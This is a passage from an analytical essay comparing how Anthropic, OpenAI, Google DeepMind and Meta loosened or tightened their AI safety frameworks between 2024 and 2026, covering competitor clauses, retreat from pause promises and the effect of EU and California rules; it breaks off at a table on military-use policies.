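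The fit is suggestive, but it covers only three companies in one spring. DeepMind's previous revision, in September 2025, doesn't fit, because DeepMind loosened about half of its commitments even though it was not the strictest of the companies. Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores on several criteria as a result. For example, DeepMind replaced three named councils that would oversee safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function".

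Even without a common standard drawing the companies together, their frameworks would move somewhat toward the middle, because a company with a long, detailed framework has many promises to cut, while a company with a thin one can do little but add. This effect is similar to regression to the mean.

### Why the weights matter

A count weights major and minor promises equally, and Meta's April 2026 revision shows how much this can affect the result.

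Under Meta's first framework, the measure for a model with a "high" level of risk was "Do not release". In the new one it is "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts this as one of the 11 loosened commitments. Suppose that it has a weight of *w*, that each of the other 10 has a weight of 1, and that each of the 13 strengthened commitments also has a weight of 1. Leaving the additions aside, the net change is:

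13 − 10 − *w* = 3 − *w*

Meta tightened its framework by 2 if *w* is 1, but loosened it by 7 if *w* is 10. The revision is a loosening overall if the release rule matters more than three times as much as a typical line.

The additions can reverse the answer again. If the 57 new commitments get full weight, the net change is 60 − *w*, which is a tightening of 50 even if *w* is 10. If they get a tenth of full weight, they add only 5.7, and the net change with *w* at 10 is a loosening of 1.3. A tenth may be too low for a whole new risk domain. But a statement counts as a commitment even if the company says only that it "may" do something, so some additions could deserve very little weight.

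Whether the release rule became looser is a judgment call. Under the old text, Meta already had to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate levels. The new text forbids external deployment unless there is strong additional evidence that the mitigations can withstand attacks and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The default is weaker, but the standard of evidence is more explicit. This is one of the mixed cases that Zhu's rule counts as a weakening.

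Anthropic's version 3.0 raises the same problem. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. They became more positive after a closer reading. Anthropic had added Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models every three to six months and explain its decisions to proceed, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund thought these additions helped compensate for what Anthropic had removed. Their two judgments differed in how much weight they gave each change, so counting the changes more carefully would not have settled whether the framework had loosened.

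### Strictness and the direction of change

The share of changes that loosen a framework doesn't show how strict the framework is afterward. A company can cut most of its promises and still have more left than a rival that has just added some. Grades are one way to measure strictness.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of outside experts grade frameworks for its *AI Safety Index*. The winter edition (2025) covers evidence up to November 8, 2025, and the next edition (2026) covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. The major revisions of early 2026 fall between these two cutoff dates.

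| Company | Framework grade, winter 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 | Loosening share of the major revision in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 93% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | no revision |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 38% |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 46% |

The grades match the counts for Meta but not for the other two companies that revised their frameworks. Anthropic's grade rose after the revision that loosened the most, even though the panel criticized all four companies for retreating from promises to pause. DeepMind's grade fell after a revision that mostly tightened its framework.

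The reviewers' comments explain part of this. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it for outside checks on compliance and outside reviews of its Risk Reports. They faulted DeepMind for having no audit mechanism and no clear authority over safety decisions. But DeepMind had removed the names of its three councils by September 2025, so the text was already unclear about authority when the previous panel gave DeepMind a C+.

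A change of a third of a grade may not mean much. The Future of Life Institute averages the grades of whichever reviewers covered a topic, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. Between the editions, two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. The grades also aren't fully independent of the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, because the Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, where they did that work.

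The grades may not be strong evidence, but they don't support convergence, because Anthropic was one point ahead of Meta both before and after the revisions. On the American scale that the Institute uses, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a D+ 1.3, while a B− is worth 2.7 and a C− 1.7.

### Text, application and practice

The counts and the framework grades mainly measure what companies have written, but a company can also change how it applies an unchanged text. Suppose a developer keeps the wording of its cyberattack threshold but spends two days instead of two weeks trying to draw out a new model's full abilities in testing. Fewer models will reach the threshold, and a comparison of documents will show no change.

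A company can also loosen its framework without immediately changing its safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards when it adopted version 3.0, but weakened its promises about the future. For example, it had planned to require security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights of a more capable model, and it now recommends this for the whole industry instead. The 93% figure therefore reflects a large change in what Anthropic has promised, but is little evidence of how it protected its models right after the change.

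A company may also not follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. A researcher who relied on xAI's documents would therefore date its loosening to August, a month after Grok 4's release.

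This gap affects the ranking of the companies as well as the dates. Stelling and colleagues, who score only the text of frameworks, put Meta one point ahead of DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated companies on a broader set of safety practices, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Which company looks stricter depends on the measure, so it is hard to say what convergence would predict for either.

Shared pressure is particularly likely to change companies' practices before their published frameworks. A manager can shorten a test with one decision, while changing a published framework invites questions from journalists. Companies could therefore all be weakening their safety practices under the same pressure even if their frameworks show no shared trend.

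### What company announcements leave out

Most people read the announcement or the change log instead of comparing two versions of a framework line by line. Zhu asked what these readers would learn from the company's own account about each material change, including additions. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and xAI published none for its four.

These eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The account made clear what had changed and in which direction for 140 of them. For another 134, it mentioned the kind of commitment but left out the direction or the substance, and it omitted the remaining 118 entirely. This means 64% of the changes were silent under a strict standard, which requires the account to explain the change, and 30% under a lenient one, which requires only some mention of it.

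The strict figure is more robust than the lenient one. Coders found it hard to agree on whether an announcement was partial or full, and the two additional Claude models reached agreement of only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu's repeated reviews moved the strict figure from 67% to 64%, but the lenient one from 53% to 30%. Both figures also depend on how finely one divides a text. Counting by section instead of by commitment gives 49% and 20%.

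A longer account of a framework's changes is not necessarily more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent by the strict standard. DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358 words long, and 48% of the changes were silent.

Companies clearly announced a smaller share of their weakenings than of their strengthenings, so a comparison based on their announcements would understate the loosening. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard the difference almost disappears, so companies mostly mention the subject of a weakening without saying that it is one. Weakenings made up 78% of the material changes to existing commitments in the eight revisions, but 69% of the changes that the companies clearly announced.

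That is a modest bias overall, but nearly all of it comes from DeepMind. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the share of weakenings among clearly announced changes is within about five percentage points of the true share. For version 3.0, DeepMind's accounts clearly identified 3 of 7 strengthenings and none of the 17 weakenings. For version 3.1, they clearly identified 8 of 10 strengthenings and none of the 6 weakenings. A reader of these accounts would conclude that DeepMind had tightened its existing commitments both times.

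DeepMind, for example, had defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", without the number or the years, though Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical capability levels.

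It can also matter which of a company's accounts one reads. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", but the change log at the back of the framework lists a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta had also made earlier changes without giving any account of them. In March 2025, it replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version label, and deleted the words that had made the framework cover models that only matched the most advanced ones.

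In September 2025, five months after OpenAI loosened its framework, DeepMind added manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had dropped. The same revision also loosened about half of DeepMind's earlier commitments. Anyone comparing the companies who missed that loosening would mistake DeepMind for a company tightening alone, which the simple inference takes as evidence of learning.

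## Clauses tied to competitors and the retreat from promises to pause

The four frameworks moved in different directions overall, but the companies look more alike on two provisions, and if one pressure is acting on the whole industry, it ought to show there. By April 2025, all four frameworks had wording that tied safeguards or risk estimates to what other developers had released. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

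### How each company came to refer to its rivals

Competitor clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in a given year, or the company's own previous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies and the Shanghai AI Lab. It found that at least six companies, including the four compared here, also used a competitor's model as a baseline, some only implicitly. This would be odd in other industries. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut its safety measures because more passengers had died on a rival's flights.

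Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a narrow clause that let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. One example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the clause to ordinary competition. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

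Google DeepMind's first framework had no clause tied to competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted this line in September 2025 but kept a narrower permission to lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also kept a remark that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That remark is about how well safeguards work and doesn't by itself permit Google to drop any.

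Meta built a comparison with competitors into the risk thresholds of its first framework. A model reached the "critical" level only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. A rival's release of an equally capable model could therefore lower the risk rating of Meta's own model without Meta invoking any exception, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test. Because the test was in Meta's first framework, it did not loosen an earlier policy.

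OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents it as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". To lower its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

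The clauses had diverged further by 2026. OpenAI kept its clause while it worked on rewriting its policy, and Google kept its remark about industry-wide adoption in version 3.1. Meta now requires evidence that the mitigations work before it releases a high-risk model, whatever its rivals have done. Anthropic, by contrast, moved its dependence on rivals from a footnote to the center of its policy.

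### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer contains this promise.

Anthropic also dropped a threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. The timing is equally consistent with learning, since the company had found that it could not measure the threshold well, and with pressure, since a demanding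 obligation was about to take effect.

Anthropic has replaced the general promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two cover "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
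| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

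If Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless, neither of its promises to delay applies, however dangerous the model, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. Williams and Freund describe the new policy as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short, but now it starts lower and adds stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

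Some checks remain. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause in other circumstances too, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it is not obliged to.

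Anthropic's reasons include both what it learned and the outside pressure it faced. Its announcement said that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the policy's higher safeguards alone. For instance, the strictest security standard in a report by the research organization RAND is "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also publicly cited competition.

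These reasons support different parts of the rewrite. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to redraw thresholds and publish fuller risk assessments, but they don't justify making a pause depend on rivals, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could just as well pause sooner. Anthropic bases that change on the collective action problem, and the pressure it describes lay mostly in the future. The policy states that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic also said that it had put its existing ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost.

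How much Anthropic loosened its policy depends on how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

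Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the lost promise, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they preferred. They still considered this a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying deployment would cause much less alarm. They added that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it does.

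### Whether all four companies weakened a promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. In its summary, the Institute wrote that reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed findings that remark comes from one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic alone. Axios then attributed the criticism to the whole panel in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noting that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI.

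The frameworks support the finding to different degrees. Anthropic's case is clear, because the company deleted the promise.

OpenAI kept its promise but added an exception. Its April 2025 framework still requires safeguards for "High" and "Critical" models, but the reviewers objected that OpenAI can adjust these requirements in response to competitors. They described the clause fairly, but it was already more than a year old when the Institute reported this retreat.

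The evidence on Google DeepMind is contradictory. The Institute says the company has effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, but in December 2025 METR counted it among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Either the company removed those conditions in April 2026, in a revision that otherwise mostly tightened its framework, or METR accepted weaker wording than the Institute's reviewers did. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, describes a rule that an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad deployment, which can hold back a release but does not commit the company to stop training.

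Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" supports the finding for deployment, but it doesn't show that Meta abandoned a promise to stop development.

"Weakened" is a defensible description of all four companies' changes, but "voided" clearly fits only Anthropic's. The changes that can be dated happened in April 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, and they took different forms. Treating all four as instances of one event exaggerates how closely the companies moved together.

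In 2026 some of the companies also began to speak in favor of pausing. The Institute reports that, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None offered to stop first, and all made their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

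### Shared pressure or one company following another

Anthropic was first, broadening its competitor clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind's clause came sixteen weeks later, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that same month, and OpenAI added its clause exactly six months after Anthropic. This order is weak evidence that the others followed Anthropic because, as Manski warned, an observer who can choose any time lag will find a leader in almost any set of dates. Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks with implicit comparisons to rivals in February 2025. So many may have appeared that month because companies had promised in Seoul to write them.

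The wording is more informative. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses have the same structure. When another developer reaches a threshold without "equivalent" (Anthropic) or "comparable" (OpenAI) safeguards, the company's own safeguards achieve less, and it may lower them if it publicly acknowledges the risk or the change. Google DeepMind's line concerned the behavior of the whole field, and Meta's test defines what it means for a model to cause harm. So if any company borrowed the clause, OpenAI probably borrowed it from Anthropic.

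OpenAI's clause still differs from Anthropic's in three ways. Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to build a system that passed a threshold, whereas OpenAI must confirm that the rival already has such a system. OpenAI also added a requirement to stay more protective than the rival and left out the duty to lobby the government. The differences could mean that OpenAI read Anthropic's clause and wanted to repair it, or that it met the same problem independently.

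No company acknowledges borrowing its clause from another. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues reproduce mentions another developer's framework. OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for their insights into its update as a whole, and Google describes its framework as informed by the broader conversation about such documents. These statements show that the companies paid attention to one another, but not that they did so when writing these clauses. The evidence of imitation is better for frameworks in general. Williams and Freund say that many companies modeled theirs on Anthropic's, and Anthropic counts the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success of its policy.

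Competition alone does not easily explain why Google DeepMind deleted its broad clause about competitors in September 2025. OpenAI had added a clause of its own only five months earlier, which if anything gave Google more reason to keep its clause. The deletion was also a reversal, and Adam proposed reversals as a sign that decision-makers learn from one another, although Google may have reconsidered without looking at other developers.

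The retreat on pausing gives a more recent test. When Anthropic published version 3.0, Williams and Freund worried that others would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Meta replaced its "Do not release" rule 43 days after version 3.0 came out. But six weeks is a short time to rewrite a framework with 57 new commitments, so Meta had probably begun its draft before Anthropic's announcement. Meta also did not tie the new rule to rivals, which it might have done if it were following Anthropic's reasoning.

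The evidence that one company followed another is suggestive for OpenAI's clause and weak for the pause promises. Competition clearly mattered to Anthropic, which said so, but Anthropic was responding to what rivals might do. Looking only for rivals' earlier revisions would miss that kind of response.

### How one company's loosening can permit another's

In a competitor clause, a company states in advance the conditions under which it may lower its safety standards to follow a rival. Observers therefore don't have to infer from behavior alone that one company's policy could depend on another's.

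Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models and safeguards of strength 10. A runs short of money and cuts its safeguards to 4. B has a clause like OpenAI's, which requires it only to stay above the weaker rival, so it drops to 5. C has a clause like Google DeepMind's from February 2025, which depends on the field as a whole. C stays at 10 when only A has cut its safeguards, but after B cuts too, C drops to 5 to match B.

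Only A had a problem of its own, yet the average loosening is (6 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 5.3. A loosened by about 0.7 more than this average, and B and C by about 0.3 less. Someone comparing the companies would therefore attribute nearly all the loosening to an industry-wide cause, even though it began with A's finances. The right remedy also depends on the cause. If A restored its safeguards, B and C would lose their justification for the lower level, but if a price war had affected all three, restoring one company's safeguards would do nothing about it.

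B's rule of staying above its rival limits the fall only if B judges the rival's safeguards correctly. Now suppose that B and C both stand at 10 and there is no careless rival. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 2 and allows itself to drop to 1 above its estimate. B estimates C at 8 and moves to 9. C then estimates B at 7 and moves to 8, B estimates C at 6 and moves to 7, and so on. Both keep lowering their safeguards under a rule that OpenAI included specifically to avoid a race to the bottom.

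Williams and colleagues consider such errors likely. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot infer all of them from a model's behavior. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work. Capabilities are no easier to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

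### Whether the clauses reflect a correct insight

Perhaps several companies adopted competitor clauses because the reasoning behind them is sound. If a freely available model will already help someone build a weapon, another company's filters on an equally capable model may protect few people, and the money spent on them could do more good elsewhere. A rival's release is then evidence about how effective a company's own safeguards are, so it changes E in Braun and Gilardi's condition, even if it also changes the payoff U. Anthropic and OpenAI both defend their clauses this way. Williams and colleagues found that no framework explicitly mentioned competitive disadvantage, although matching a weaker rival would save time and money.

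Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive, but argue that it works only under certain conditions. For misuse, attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

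The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of users. If A has a tenth of all users and B and C have the rest, the number of people exposed to A's lower standard rises tenfold when B and C adopt it. The risk of loss of control grows with the number of poorly protected models. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones have almost a 2% chance, and the models might also make each other more dangerous.

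Small increases can also accumulate without anyone noticing. If ten companies in turn each accept a 2% rise in total risk as too small to matter, the total ends up about 22% higher. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company that recognized a risk, protected against it and then removed the protection because of a rival would struggle to claim in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

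If an insight about marginal risk produced a clause, the clause should cover only the risks to which that reasoning applies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording comes closest, because it concerns security for models that resemble publicly available ones, and a thief gains little by stealing such a model. Replacing the broader February wording with this looks like learning. The European Union's code of practice appears to permit a similar comparison with open models for security risks.

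The other two clauses are broader than the insight justifies. OpenAI's clause covers every category it tracks, including AI self-improvement, although the condition about overall risk should rule out the worst uses of the clause if OpenAI applies it honestly. Anthropic's October 2024 clause applied to any of its capability thresholds. In version 3.0, Anthropic made its promises to delay models that could automate AI research depend on rivals, even though this is where several poorly controlled systems are most likely to add to one another's danger.

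Anthropic's defense of version 3.0 goes beyond marginal risk to an argument about collective action, which is correct only if Anthropic's presence among the leading developers prevents more harm than its own models add. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss the benefits of its presence in a Risk Report when it relies on marginal risk to justify proceeding, but doesn't specify how large those benefits must be.

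## Competition, politics and law as shared causes

AI developers have competed for as long as safety frameworks have existed, so an observer can blame competition for almost any revision. A particular event is easier to test as a cause. It has to come before the revision, with enough time for a company to draft a new text. The companies with the most at stake should change their frameworks more than the others, and the clauses they change should be ones that the event made more burdensome or less useful.

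### The candidate events

| Date | Event | Most exposed companies | Clauses it should affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris | Those without a framework, including Meta | None in particular |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone can download | Meta, which also gave away its models, and OpenAI, which sold reasoning models | Slow tests, and safeguards that freely available models lack |
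| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI | All four | Promises to work with the government on safety |
| February 10, 2025 | The Paris summit opens | Those without a framework | None in particular |
| July 10, 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which signed it | Risk categories, change logs and review dates |
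| January 1, 2026 | California's law on frontier AI takes effect | All four | Promises that a company might fail to keep |
| January 9, 2026 | The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts | Its suppliers, especially Anthropic | Limits on military use |

OpenAI's reported cuts to testing time in spring 2025 are also evidence about competition, but they are one company's response rather than an event that affected all four companies.

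### Two events on one day

DeepSeek released R1 on the day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so readers cannot tell from the date of a later safety policy revision which event mattered.

Neither event can have started the trend toward competitor clauses, because Anthropic had extended its clause to ordinary competition 97 days earlier, in October 2024. Google DeepMind's broad clause came 15 days after the events, which left very little time to draft and approve a policy. Among the companies that added a clause to an existing framework, only OpenAI did so late enough for either event to be a likely cause.

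The content of OpenAI's April 2025 revision provides slightly more evidence about its causes. R1 was a capable model whose answers no company could filter once people had downloaded it, and OpenAI's new clause covers this kind of situation. The executive order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, so its revocation should mainly have affected promises to cooperate with officials. One such promise did weaken. In its first framework, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access", but Zhu found that only a discretionary clause on outside evaluations survives in version 2. So the revision contains a change that plausibly matches each event, and it may well have had both causes.

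The companies' differing exposure to competition from DeepSeek's R1 slightly supports the view that R1 prompted the policy changes. Meta competed with DeepSeek most directly, and its unannounced edit of March 2025, which exempted models that only matched the best available, would have suited a company trying to catch up with R1. Anthropic, which does not give away its models, made only two small revisions that spring. But anyone who ranks the companies' exposure after reading their revisions will usually find a ranking that fits.

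Shorter testing is the change a race would be most likely to produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The new framework also calls for more automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent model updates. This call for automation fits competition well, but it can't be tied to R1, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the reviews may have started to shrink long before DeepSeek released R1. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". If he is right, OpenAI learned to test faster. Without comparable reports about the other three companies, the shorter reviews show at most that OpenAI was under pressure.

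The Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI, adds little to the political explanation because it opened six days after Google's revision. The political mood in Washington also doesn't explain why Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year, because the same administration was already in office when OpenAI dropped its own.

### Deadlines and the duty to revise

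The summit mattered more as a deadline. The Seoul promise put the most pressure on companies that had no framework yet, and most of the bunching in February 2025 came from them. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which dated its first draft February 10, the day the summit opened. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks and did not revise them until March 31 and April, respectively. Google fits this pattern less well because it had published a framework in May 2024 but still revised it in the week before the summit.

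A deadline explains when companies publish changes to their safety policies but not whether they loosen or tighten them. Suppose company A decides in June that its rules are too strict, and company B decides in September that its own are too lax. Both must review their frameworks by the end of December, so they wait and publish in the same week. Someone who knew only the publication dates would infer a common shock, although the companies reached opposite conclusions three months apart.

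European and Californian law now creates deadlines of this kind. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to assess its framework every twelve months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Reasons include a serious incident involving its own or a similar model, a material change in a model's capabilities, and a safeguard that has become less effective. Every update needs a version number, a date and a change log that describes how and why the text changed. The signatory must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

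California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, three months before it took effect.

A developer that reviews its rules each year can find a rule too strict as easily as too lax. The European code somewhat favors tightening rules, because it calls for frameworks that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached.

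California's SB 53 could also push companies toward weaker promises. It requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and bars it from making materially misleading statements about its compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. A company that broke an ambitious promise before 2026 mainly risked its reputation, but it now also risks a fine, so replacing "will" with "may" has become more attractive.

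Loosening did not become more common after the law took effect, as it should have if that effect were strong. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before January 1, 2026, and 72% afterward. For the four companies alone, the shares were 83% before and 73% after. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for most of the later loosening.

Companies can also avoid the pressure by writing a second document. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that California's law requires. It sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On OpenAI's reading, the legal duty to comply applies to the new document, so the law gave the company little reason to soften the old one.

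Moving commitments to another document can also make a framework look looser than it is, as when Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance document with version 3.0. But in the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found that only 8 of 187 loosened commitments had moved elsewhere.

### Testing the European code against Meta

California's law affects all four companies in much the same way, so it is hard to test its effect by comparing companies that are more and less exposed to it. The European code allows a better comparison because, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it and Meta declined.

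The test needs a clause that the code calls for and that no other likely cause would produce. Harmful manipulation is a better marker than loss of control. The code names it as one of four risks that signatories must always consider, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, and just before the code was published, none of the four main frameworks had a threshold for it. SB 53 does cover loss of control, so the law could explain why Meta, which hadn't signed the code, added that risk to its framework in April 2026.

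| Company | Signed the code | In main framework, June 2025 | In main framework, June 2026 | In separate legal document, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | No (dropped in April 2025) | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | – |

All three signatories took up manipulation within a year, and Meta did not. OpenAI is the most persuasive case, because it had recently decided that manipulation did not belong in its framework and then included it in a document written to satisfy the law. Its commitment is limited, however, since it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no risk tiers for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

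Google's case is weaker evidence of the code's influence. Google added its threshold 74 days after the final text came out and credited its own research. Drafts of the code had circulated since November 2024, so Google had time to prepare for it, but it could also have decided to add the threshold independently.

The comparison has other weaknesses. If exactly one of the four companies had ignored manipulation for reasons unrelated to the code, Meta would still have had a one-in-four chance of being that company. Meta also chose not to sign, and a company that dislikes such duties is less likely to add them for any reason. xAI, a fourth signatory, fits the pattern poorly. It accepted only the code's safety chapter, and the Future of Life Institute lists malicious use and loss of control as the two main risks in the framework that xAI published 41 days later.

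Meta remained subject to European law after refusing to sign the Code of Practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them starting a year later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that the code might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. Meta was therefore less exposed to European regulation than the signatories, but still exposed, so comparing it with them probably understates the effect of European law.

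Comparing whole frameworks instead of one risk gives a different result. Anthropic, a signatory, made the largest loosening revision after the code came out, and Meta, which did not sign, made by far the most additions. A code that demands state-of-the-art frameworks should have tightened the signatories' texts more than Meta's. European law is therefore a poor explanation for the loosening, though it explains well why a new category appeared in three companies' documents.

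### The reversal of limits on military use

All four companies have rewritten their policies on military use as well as their safety frameworks. Each once restricted military uses of its AI and has since sought defense work. If a common pressure acts on the companies, it may also be visible in these changes. The Future of Life Institute provides a dated record of them.

| Company | Earlier limit | Reversal | Relative to January 20, 2025 |
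|---|---|---|---|
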